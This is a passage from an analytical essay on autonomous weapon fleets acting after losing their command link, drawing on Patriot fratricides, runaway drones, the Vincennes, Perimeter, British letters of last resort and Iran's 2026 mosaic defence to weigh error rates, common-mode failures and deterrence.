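Accident inquiries examine failures, which companies can leave out when they choose which trials to announce. The better inquiries establish what the machine did, what people did, and whether the machine and the people were in contact. No public inquiry covers a decentralised fleet that lost its command link. The nearest evidence comes from air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft and from drones that flew the wrong way after losing contact.

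### A Patriot battery with only a radio

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system in which a small crew in a trailer controls a radar, a computer and several missile launchers. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot battery was there mainly to protect troops from ballistic missiles, but it could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Its computer recognised these partly by their flight path. The criteria were very broad because they covered missile types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The battery crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and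 they fired after having about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and couldn't see the wider picture of what was flying, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. The inquiry listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as one of eight contributory factors. "Autonomous" here meant that the battery was working on its own, and a person still decided to fire.

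The Tornado should also have identified itself. Coalition aircraft carried transponders that answered a coded radio challenge in either an encrypted mode (Mode 4) or an unencrypted one (Mode 1). The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure. The British inquiry found that the battery lacked only the Mode 1 codes, and that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. This contradicts Scharre's claim in *Army of None* that the battery couldn't have read the signal anyway because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry also thought the battery's isolation might have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

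The American investigation blamed the transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry disputed neither point but also criticised the rules.

This accident comes closest of those here to the conditions of the fallback, although the crew still had some radio contact. Scharre reports that the lieutenant in charge radioed other batteries to ask whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars may have been in the wrong place to see it.

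### The precaution that led to a second shootdown

Patriot can either wait for a person to approve each shot or fire automatically unless a person stops it. Scharre writes that after the Tornado was lost, the Army told batteries to wait for approval before firing at anti-radiation missiles. They could still fire automatically at ballistic missiles, which leave less time to react. Crews also kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone switched them to ready.

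On 2 April a battery on the road to Baghdad detected a ballistic missile that didn't exist. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. He writes that a battalion-level officer gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. According to Scharre, two missiles flew to where the false target should have been, searched for a target, and found a US Navy F/A-18. They killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. White's transponder was working, and Patriot's radar had correctly shown the jet as an aircraft.

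The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a different account from an official summary, in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile and the centre ordered the launch. The accounts may differ partly because an order to ready the launchers was recorded as an order to fire. Hawley's version is more detailed, and Hawley took part in the Army's later study of the shootdowns, but the public accounts don't establish which version is correct.

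This time the link worked, and it made the mistake worse. According to the summary quoted in the Post, matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The standby rule, which the Army had introduced to prevent another accident, also contributed to this one, because it gave an order to prepare the effect of an order to fire.

### Drones that didn't follow their lost-link instructions

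On 2 August 2010, a Fire Scout, a robotic helicopter that the US Navy was testing, lost its command link about 75 minutes after taking off from Patuxent River in Maryland, according to FlightGlobal (2010). Its program should have brought it back to base, but it flew about 37 kilometres in the wrong direction, into restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* puts the helicopter about 64 kilometres from the city.

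The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine. The helicopter abandoned the routine and flew on. The operators switched to a second ground station, restored the link and landed it safely. The Associated Press' *Errant drone near DC almost met by fighter jets* (2010) reports that by then the military had discussed shooting it down and almost launched fighters.

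The fault lay in the switch from commanded flight to the lost-link routine, and few trials have tested that switch in weapons. Such a fault appears only if a message arrives at exactly the wrong moment, so testers can easily miss it. Under jamming, however, a link may drop and return many times. If the fault affected one dropout in 1,000, it would occur about five times in a fleet of 500 units whose links each dropped ten times.

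The US Air Force had a similar problem on 13 September 2009, when operators lost control of an armed Reaper drone on a combat mission in Afghanistan and it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. The US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* states that a piloted aircraft brought it down in a remote area, without harming any civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), citing a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents, adds that the Reaper was heading for Tajikistan. An F-15E fighter knocked out its engine with a missile. The operators then regained control at the last minute and steered it into a mountainside.

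Once a weapon has lost its link, its operators can stop it only by shooting it down. This worked for one large drone whose position the Air Force knew, but stopping hundreds of small ones this way would be as hard as defending against an enemy swarm.

Two Predators, an older and smaller type of drone than the Reaper, failed to return to base after losing contact in the spring of 2009. Air Combat Command reports that the first was carrying a Hellfire missile and that searchers found its wreckage the next day. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009), nobody found the second. In September 2017 another Predator lost its link, and U.S. Air Force investigators, who had no wreckage to examine, could not explain why the crew never regained the link.

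A lost-link routine can also start correctly but at the wrong time. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021) describes a Reaper that was rolling down a runway in Kuwait after landing in September 2020. Another crew tried to launch a second Reaper on the same radio frequency, and the first lost its link and turned off course. Its lost-link procedure then started while it was still on the ground, and the aircraft left the runway and suffered catastrophic damage.

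None of these drones attacked anything, because none had software that could choose a target and fire. Most were only supposed to fly home, which is one of the simplest automated behaviours.

### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the crew believed the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing.

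The ship's computers had the right information. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the data tapes show the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting the same identification code throughout. But people in the ship's combat centre reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) called the shootdown a tragic accident, and its investigators thought stress may have led the crew to distort what the data showed.

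The captain had told a superior by radio that the ship would fire if the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles. The superior agreed, but wanted the aircraft warned first. The radio link didn't help because the superior was relying on the crew's mistaken account. A nearby American frigate, the Sides, had independent information, but its crew identified the aircraft as non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired.

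Human crews still misidentify friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in the Red Sea, hours after the group's first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. Both aviators ejected and survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also describes a near miss. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the Navy blamed poor joint training and a ship's crew whose members didn't challenge one another forcefully enough. People called for a ceasefire, but the ship's crew ignored or didn't hear them. A working link didn't prevent the mistake, as was also the case with the laser at Fort Hancock in Texas.

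| Case | What the machine did | What people did | State of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Recorded a climbing airliner | Reported a descending fighter, and fired | Working |
| Tornado, 2003 | Classified a friendly aircraft as a missile | Trusted the classification, and fired | Radio only, through another battery |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Tracked a missile that didn't exist, then fired automatically | Ordered launchers to ready | Working |
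| Reaper, 2009 | Flew on towards the border | Shot out its engine | Lost, then restored at the end |
| Fire Scout, 2010 | Abandoned its lost-link routine | Regained control from a second station | Lost, then restored |

### How much can so few accidents prove?

The accidents show that particular failures can happen. One Fire Scout is enough to refute the claim that a drone programmed to return home will always do so. But the accidents can't establish how often such failures happen. Patriots fired at 11 targets in the 2003 war, nine of them real missiles and two of them friendly aircraft. If those engagements were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of mistaken ones would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. Scharre gives the share of "fratricides" as 3 in 12, but this includes an American F-16 that fired at a Patriot radar, which wasn't an error by a Patriot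 battery.

For drones, even the number of attempts is unknown. The Register describes lost links as routine and says operators almost always regain control soon afterwards, but those uneventful cases don't lead to inquiries. Combining company announcements, which leave out failures, with accident reports, which leave out successes, wouldn't produce a reliable rate.

Armies also tend to forget near misses. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports from the 1991 Gulf War that Patriot's automatic mode had nearly caused attacks on friendly aircraft. No such attack took place, and Hawley thinks the Army became complacent and relied too much on the automatic mode. Scharre adds that tests before the 2003 war showed that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the fault or mentioned it in the operators' training. According to ARI, the conditions for good oversight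 are largely fixed once a weapon enters service.

The older accidents also involved different technology. Patriot's computer followed rules that engineers had written, whereas a modern drone may use a neural network trained on images. Wood and colleagues warn against carrying criticisms from one kind of system to another. A neural network might well have recognised the Tornado, but it might also have made mistakes that Patriot never would. The case for applying Patriot's lessons to a fleet is strongest where they don't depend on the type of software, as with missing information, rushed decisions and faults that several units share.

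### Ten targets among a thousand objects

An engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Nearly everything on the radar there would have been hostile, but nearly everything over Iraq in 2003 was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriots had to engage.

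This ratio can matter as much as the quality of the software. Suppose a drone's software examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are valid targets. It catches 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else:

- Correctly flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Wrongly flagged: 990 × 0.01 = 9.9

The software classifies about 99 per cent of the objects correctly, yet more than half of those it flags are not valid targets. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were valid targets, as might happen near a tank column, it would flag 475 correctly and only five wrongly. A success rate from a test range full of military vehicles is therefore a poor guide to how the same drone would perform on a road full of refugees. To cut the share of wrong flags to 5 per cent in the first case, designers would have to reduce false alarms from 1 in 100 non-targets to about 1 in 2,000.

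The ratio also gets worse as the fleet succeeds. Once the drones have destroyed the 9.5 targets they recognised, an average of about half a target remains among some 980 other objects. If they search again, and changes in light or viewing angle cause new mistakes at the same rate, they will wrongly flag about ten more objects and correctly flag less than half a target. An operator with a working link could see that little was left to attack and end the mission. A cut-off fleet would need an instruction to stop after one search, or a good estimate of how many targets there were at the start.

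Patriot did much better than this imaginary drone, shooting down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about 1 in 20,000. But there were so few real missiles that these two mistakes made up 18 per cent of its engagements. To cut that share to 1 per cent, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about 1 in 450,000 flights. The Defense Science Board similarly noted that with 60 batteries deployed, there could have been millions of occasions when one of them observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone.

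### Five hundred units out of contact

A large fleet has many more chances to make a mistake than a single weapon. Suppose 500 units lose their command link, and each meets 40 objects that aren't valid targets before it stops. Together they make 20,000 decisions where they should hold fire. If the errors are independent, the results are as follows:

| Error rate for each non-target | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
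|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2% |

At the highest of these error rates, a single unit would still have a 96 per cent chance of getting through its 40 encounters without a mistake, so it would look excellent in a trial. Commanders would discover the problem only when they used hundreds of units at once.

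Testing for the lowest rate is far harder. By a statistical rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no errors, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ n. To show that a unit makes fewer than one mistake per million non-targets, they would need about three million encounters without an error. At 40 encounters a flight, that is 75,000 flights. Simulations can easily supply that many encounters, but they can't show how the software copes with objects and conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

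Whether 20 wrong attacks are acceptable depends on what the units hit and what the alternative would be. Twenty warheads wasted on burnt-out trucks would matter much less than one that hit an ambulance. Artillery and bombing also kill people unintentionally, and a commander might reasonably compare the fleet with those. An advocate who does this calculation must at least state an error rate instead of just calling the weapons "highly reliable".

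### When every unit has the same fault

The table assumes that each decision is independent of the others, which isn't true of units that share software, sensors or data. Suppose the fleet's software never makes a mistake on bare ground, but takes 10 per cent of non-targets for targets when there is snow. If snow lies on one day in 100, the average error rate is 1 in 1,000, the same as in the table's first row, but all the errors happen on the snowy days.

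On 99 days out of 100, the fleet attacks nothing by mistake, so tests flown only in summer would find no errors. On the snowy day, each unit has a 98.5 per cent chance of picking at least one wrong target (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). If every unit has one warhead and finds no valid target first, about 493 of the 500 will attack a wrong target.

A very low average error rate does not protect a fleet either. In the table, a fleet with an error rate of one in a million has a 2 per cent chance of making any wrong attack, and if it did, it would almost certainly make only one. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that the battlefield contains something the tests missed, like the snow, then the most likely serious accident involves hundreds of wrong attacks. The table's last row does not include this risk.

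Common-mode failures also make agreement between units weaker evidence. If three independent observers each reported a false missile 1 per cent of the time, all three would do so by chance only once in a million. On 2 April 2003 two Patriot batteries and their command centre all wrongly reported a missile. They used the same kind of equipment and knew of one another's reports. Scharre thinks the false track probably came from interference between neighbouring Patriot radars, which stood in a line along the highway instead of in their usual spread-out pattern. If he is right, having more radars nearby helped to create the false track as well as to corroborate it.

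Commanders can limit the harm by letting fewer units fight on when the link fails. If only 50 of the 500 units have permission, the snowy day leads to about 49 wrong attacks instead of 493, but the fallback is also a tenth as strong. The choice is easier when errors are independent, because a commander can then predict the losses fairly accurately and decide whether to accept them.

### The arguments of Scharre and Perrow

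In *Army of None*, Scharre argues that an autonomous weapon can do more damage than one that waits for approval, even if it fails no more often, because it can keep acting after something goes wrong. He illustrates this with *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which an enchanted broom goes on fetching water after the cistern is full. If the broom had stopped for permission after each trip, the same bad instruction would have caused only a small spill.

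If a faulty weapon attacks every ten minutes, an operator who sees the first wrong attack can stop it there. A weapon with the same fault, no link and a two-hour time limit might make 12 wrong attacks. This argument is persuasive, and it applies more strongly to the fallback than to almost any other use of autonomy, because a fleet enters this mode when nobody can stop it.

But an operator's approval only helps if the operator checks the system's decision. Scharre reports that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Training made it worse, since crews learned to react quickly and trust the computer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the design of controls and displays can encourage automation bias even in highly trained users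 such as pilots. An unsupervised fleet should therefore be compared with one whose supervisors sometimes approve its mistakes.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that the structure of some systems makes serious accidents inevitable, and he called these accidents "normal" for that reason, even if they are rare. Such systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so a failure in one part quickly affects others and leaves little time for anyone to step in.

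Scharre describes how this happened at Three Mile Island:

1. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor.
2. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water couldn't get through. A repair tag covered the light that would have warned the operators.
3. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to let out steam, then stuck open. Its indicator light failed too.
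4. The first failures took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours to find the stuck one.

The Tornado shootdown fits the theory well. A working transponder would have prevented it, and tighter criteria in the computer, a better link or a slower crew probably would have too. The F/A-18 shootdown fits another of Perrow's arguments, that safety measures add complexity and so create new ways to fail.

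The theory fits a cut-off fleet less neatly. Units that can't communicate can't pass false reports to each other, so the fleet is more loosely coupled. If links between units survive, they help the units divide up targets but also let a mistake spread. In either case, people have no time to step in.

Perrow's critics point to organisations that run dangerous and complicated systems with few accidents. In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a crowded deck at night. They attributed the low accident rate to constant training, overlapping checks, and a culture in which even junior sailors could stop a landing. Those methods could improve how people design and test a fleet, but nobody could step in to stop the weapons once the command link was down.

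Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen but not how many, and its supporters can always put a long safe period down to luck. A commander choosing between a fallback fleet and a fleet that stops needs an estimate of the harm from each, which the theory can't provide.

### Would frightened people do worse?

CNAS, the think tank that published Scharre's 2016 study, makes the case for automation in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). It cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan which found that mistaken identification led to about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces. People made most of those mistakes. CNAS also attributes the Vincennes shootdown to commanders having too much information to handle, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it.

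The Afghan figure is weaker evidence than it looks because people identified nearly all the targets in Afghanistan. They would have made most of the mistakes even if machines were worse at the task. A useful comparison would give people and machines the same scenes under the same time pressure and count the errors of each.

The Vincennes is a better example, because the ship's own data were correct. A program that checked the airliner's altitude and identification code could have told the captain that the aircraft was climbing and that the ship's system had recorded no military code from it. This supports using software to advise people, but it doesn't show that the software should fire by itself.

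The comparison with people also assumes that somebody has to decide whether to shoot, as on a ship under attack, where the crew will fire if the computer doesn't. A drone with no link 100 kilometres inside enemy territory can land or crash without anyone making that decision or being killed by mistake. Its owner then loses a chance to hit the enemy, which may lead to deaths elsewhere. An advocate has to weigh the fleet's mistakes against that loss, not just show that a frightened captain would have made more of them.

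### Limits on target type, area and time

CNAS also replies that designers can restrict what a weapon may attack, where, and for how long. Its best example is CAPTOR, an American seabed mine that entered service in 1979 and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. CAPTOR did not attack surface ships, there were no civilian submarines in the deep water where it was laid, and friendly crews knew where the minefields were. It could have stayed out of contact for months with very little risk to anyone except its targets.

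Limits on area, time and target type have different effects. In the example of 500 units, cutting the search area to a quarter might reduce the number of non-targets each unit meets from 40 to 10. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, expected wrong attacks would fall from 20 to five. A shorter time limit has much the same effect. But if valid targets are spread evenly, the fleet also finds only a quarter as many, so the share of attacks that are wrong doesn't change. To lower that share, commanders have to choose an area where most objects are hostile, or a type of target that civilian objects don't resemble.

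Transmitting radars and submerged submarines meet the second condition, but trucks and people don't. Limits can therefore make a fallback fairly safe for a few kinds of target, mostly at sea or in air defence, but they reduce the risk much less when a fleet hunts vehicles near a town. If a common-mode failure occurs inside the permitted area, limits only cap the number of objects it can affect.

CNAS says that eight decades of experience have shown weapons with autonomous functions to be effective, reliable and safe. Most of that experience comes from weapons that homed on targets people had chosen. There is much less experience with weapons that search for their own targets. The CAPTOR mine was built for a war with the Soviet Union that never happened, and the US Navy retired its searching version of the Tomahawk anti-ship missile without using it in combat.

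The American weapon most like a fallback drone never entered service. LOCAAS, a small flying munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War, could search about 160 square kilometres for missile launchers and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests and had limits on target type, area and time. According to CNAS, Pentagon leaders still thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially on longer searches over larger areas. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would have raised the cost, and an enemy could have jammed it.

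## Precedents and wargames on acting after command is lost

Pentagon leaders dropped LOCAAS because they feared unintended attacks. An advocate of the fallback can reply that it may deter attacks on headquarters, a benefit that accident records can't measure. An enemy gains less by destroying a country's headquarters if its forces will fight on without them.

### Making headquarters a less tempting target

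Suppose a fleet would do 100 units of damage to an enemy under normal command, but only 10 if the enemy destroyed its headquarters and the fleet had no fallback. Destroying the headquarters would then spare the enemy 90 units of damage. If a fallback let the fleet still do 60 units of damage, the strike would spare the enemy only 40. An enemy that expected the strike to lead to losses equivalent to 50 units of damage, from missiles used and retaliation, would attack in the first case but not in the second.

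An autonomous fallback deters attacks on headquarters only if the enemy knows about it and believes it would work. Even then, it protects only the commanders, because the enemy can attack the drones instead.

Wu (2026), in *When Decapitation No Longer Matters*, makes a more ambitious version of the case. The article, which Wu's own company published, is a theoretical argument about strategic retaliation and contains no data. It runs as follows:

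1. Striking first makes sense only if it reduces the retaliation that follows.
2. Attacks on forces, power stations or communications reduce retaliation mainly by affecting the few people who must authorise it.
3. If leaders authorise retaliation in advance and machines carry it out, there is nobody left whose death would prevent it.
4. Killing leaders then achieves nothing, a condition Wu calls "decapitation irrelevance", and striking first loses its purpose.

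Wu argues that the machines don't decide anything, because leaders set the rules beforehand. This fairly describes missiles aimed at fixed targets, but a drone searching for tanks has to classify each vehicle as a tank or not, which no leader can do in advance.

Wu also expects designers to set a high threshold for automatic retaliation because it would be hard to interrupt. This is plausible for nuclear weapons, but a fallback against jamming can't have a high threshold, since jamming is routine in war. The second step is the weakest, because destroying a missile prevents its launch no matter who has authority to fire it.

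Armies can also survive the loss of their leaders without autonomous weapons. *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (Yeganeh, 2026) draws on the political scientist Robert Pape's argument that modern war is too complex for leaders to direct moment by moment. Field commanders already act without waiting for approval, and strategic orders can be short enough to send by several routes. The Taliban replaced a leader killed by an American drone in 2016 and returned to power five years later. In Venezuela, by contrast, Nicolás Maduro's successor has put up only token resistance to American demands, a choice a successor would not have if an autonomous fleet kept fighting regardless.

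### A threat that nobody can withdraw

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat has to come with a promise. "Stop or I'll shoot" persuades people to stop only if they expect not to be shot when they do. An enemy has no reason to stop fighting if the fleet will keep attacking regardless. The fleet's surviving commanders may want to promise to call off the attack but be unable to keep that promise, because a recall order may not reach the fleet.

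General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that the American nuclear command system has to let forces know when to shoot, that the order is authentic and "when to stop". Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) quote him in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* and note that the system may have more than 200 separate parts.

An expiry time would end the attacks, but it would also weaken the threat. If a fleet shuts down after two hours, an enemy planning to destroy its headquarters only has to survive two hours of attacks. Removing the limit strengthens the threat but makes the war harder to end.

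Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone now called Poseidon, might be beyond recall for days after launch. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) describes it as a retaliatory weapon that could cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour after an attack had destroyed the Kremlin. It needs some autonomy because radio works poorly underwater. At 100 kilometres an hour, a 6,000-kilometre voyage would take 60 hours, so if the two governments agreed to a ceasefire on the first day, the drone might still be heading for its target.

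Autonomous forces could also make war more likely. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird argues that a country facing weapons that can attack at machine speed may strike first, for fear of being crippled if it waits. This works against the deterrence claim, because a fallback that gives an enemy less reason to attack headquarters also gives it more reason to destroy the fleet before it launches.

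Laird also worries that if one side reduces its attacks to signal that it wants to talk, the other side's weapons may exploit the lull by attacking harder. In another of his examples, NATO swarms attack Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help drive out an invading army. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same kinds of radar and command post, so Moscow might think NATO was preparing to disarm it. Commanders couldn't tell a cut-off swarm to avoid a radar that had become politically dangerous to attack.

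### When silence is a false alarm

A fallback that starts when contact is lost can start for the wrong reason. On 24 November 1961, the US Strategic Air Command simultaneously lost contact with an early-warning radar in Greenland and the headquarters of North American air defence. A Soviet attack could have caused this, so bomber crews prepared to take off. Then a bomber flying near the radar reported that the radar was still there. Contact had been lost because a motor overheated at a relay station in Colorado that carried all the supposedly separate telephone lines.

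In May 1967 a solar storm disrupted American early-warning radars, and the Air Force readied more aircraft because it suspected Soviet jamming. Space weather forecasters identified the real cause in time. In both cases people had an independent source of information and a few minutes to use it.

Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes how the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when he could not reach Moscow and American ships were dropping depth charges. These were small practice charges meant to make the submarine surface. According to one officer aboard, the captain thought war might already have begun, and other officers talked him out of firing. The submarine had lost contact partly because it was hiding underwater.

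Requiring a second sign of attack helps, as long as nothing other than an attack would cause both signs. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 1 per cent chance that an attack silences headquarters and, if there is no attack, a 10 per cent chance that a fault or a storm does.

| Trigger | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Silence alone | 9% |
| Silence plus a sensor alarm, with a 1% chance of a false alarm | 91% |
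| The same two signs, but half of all innocent silences also set off the sensor | 17% |

The last row is the most relevant to a jammed fleet, because interference that blocks its radio may disturb its other sensors too.

An enemy or a third party can deliberately cut a fleet's contact with its command while that command is still intact. An armed group that wanted two countries to fight could jam a fleet during a crisis so that its software attacked as if command had been lost. An enemy that had destroyed headquarters could instead replay old messages so that the software treated command as intact. Signing and numbering messages protects against replay, but signatures can't prove who caused a loss of contact.

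### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system for retaliating after its leaders were dead. It was called Perimeter, entered service in 1985 and is better known in the West as the Dead Hand. Most of the public account comes from a few former insiders, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it and later described it to the American analyst Bruce Blair and the journalist David Hoffman. By their account it worked like this:

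1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on. In peacetime it couldn't order a launch.
2. The system checked whether it had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff.
3. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and ground shock.
4. If all these conditions were met, authority passed to a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker.
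5. The officers could then launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The crew's instructions were to launch, so it is less certain how free they would have been to refuse. Yarynich thought an officer might see no point in destroying the rest of the world.

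The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly deter an American attack. Yarynich thought it instead removed a reason to launch at once, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved true. This is a good argument for being able to act late, but it depends on the leader trusting the system not to act on a false alarm.

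### Letters of last resort and Eisenhower's instructions

Every new British prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. Each letter stays in a safe aboard and tells the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the options include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and joining an ally's forces. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

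The crew must first be convinced that Britain has been destroyed. Their checks reportedly include listening for BBC Radio 4, which would probably still be broadcasting if only the navy's transmitters had failed. Even if Britain has been destroyed, the letter may forbid retaliation. Wu argues that retaliation deters best when it is certain, but Britain has relied for decades on enemies not knowing what the letters contain.

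In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, and he approved detailed instructions two years later. Broadly, the commanders could act if the enemy had attacked and there was no time or no way to get a decision from the president or a successor. The government kept the instructions secret for about four decades.

In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a large Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if communications failed at either end. The attack might be real but limited, and the president might be alive and want to hold back.

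### Why thousands of drones are different

In all three arrangements, authority passes only when several conditions are met, so loss of contact alone is not enough, and a person still makes the last decision. The precedents therefore support letting a surviving local officer take over a drone fleet, but give little support to passing authority to its software.

The conditions would also be harder for a drone fleet to check. A nuclear explosion produces signals that few other events produce, but a lost link has many causes that a drone can't tell apart, and a front-line drone may lose contact on every flight. Perimeter's designers could make it slow to act because they expected it to be used once or never, whereas a drone with 20 minutes of battery left can't wait an hour for confirmation.

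Nobody can put an officer beside every drone. If 500 drones each needed a decision within the same minute, one officer would have about a tenth of a second for each decision.

An advocate can fairly answer that a mistaken drone attack does far less damage than a mistaken nuclear launch, so weaker safeguards may be acceptable. But causing less damage also makes the threat of retaliation weaker. A 10 per cent chance of losing several cities may be enough to deter an attack, while the same chance of losing 50 tanks probably isn't. A conventional fallback therefore has to be much more reliable than a nuclear one to deter at all.

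### Iran's forces after 28 February 2026

The war in Iran tested the deterrence claim in a real conventional war, but with people instead of autonomous weapons. American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders on the first day. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's elite military force, had prepared for this with a doctrine called mosaic defence. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* reports that each of the 31 provinces has its own IRGC headquarters and chain of command, and that officers there can keep fighting if they lose contact with Tehran.

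The doctrine failed to deter the attack. Shuker and Milburn (2026) date the doctrine to 2005 in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, so the attackers had had two decades to learn about it. Perhaps they thought it wouldn't work, or wanted Khamenei dead anyway.

It did better at keeping Iran in the war. Iranian forces fired large barrages of missiles and drones across the region after their leaders died. Some of these attacks may have been centrally commanded, though. Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told RFE/RL that the barrages implied Iran's command system was still functioning. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center, a think tank, expected scattered units to be harder to destroy but less effective, because they couldn't concentrate their attacks.

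The war also included an attack that Iran's leaders may not have wanted, a strike on the port of Duqm in Oman, whose government had been mediating between Iran and the United States. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the strike "was not our choice", according to Al Jazeera's *Iran foreign minister suggests new supreme leader may be chosen within days*. In the same interview, quoted in The Week's *Has Iran’s elite force split up?* (2026), he described military units as "independent and somehow isolated" and acting on general instructions given in advance.

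That would be close to what critics of the fallback predict, but nobody has established who ordered the strike. IntelliNews' *Iran activates its Decentralised Mosaic Defence doctrine* describes the idea that a regional command acted alone as analysts' speculation. Araghchi also had an obvious reason to deny responsibility. Shuker and Milburn see Iran's attacks on Gulf states as a deliberate attempt to punish support for the United States. Delegation makes these explanations hard to tell apart. That is dangerous in itself, because the country that was hit has to decide how to respond without knowing whether anyone in Tehran meant to hit it.

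President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to Gulf states on 7 March and promised the attacks would stop. Riboua, in *The Regime Is Unraveling*, takes the apology as evidence that Iran's politicians had to answer for forces they no longer controlled. Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) similarly warns that a force built to fire without political direction "cannot be steered toward an exit". Araghchi had claimed instead, in a post quoted by The Soufan Center (2026), that mosaic defence let Iran decide "when—and how—war will end".

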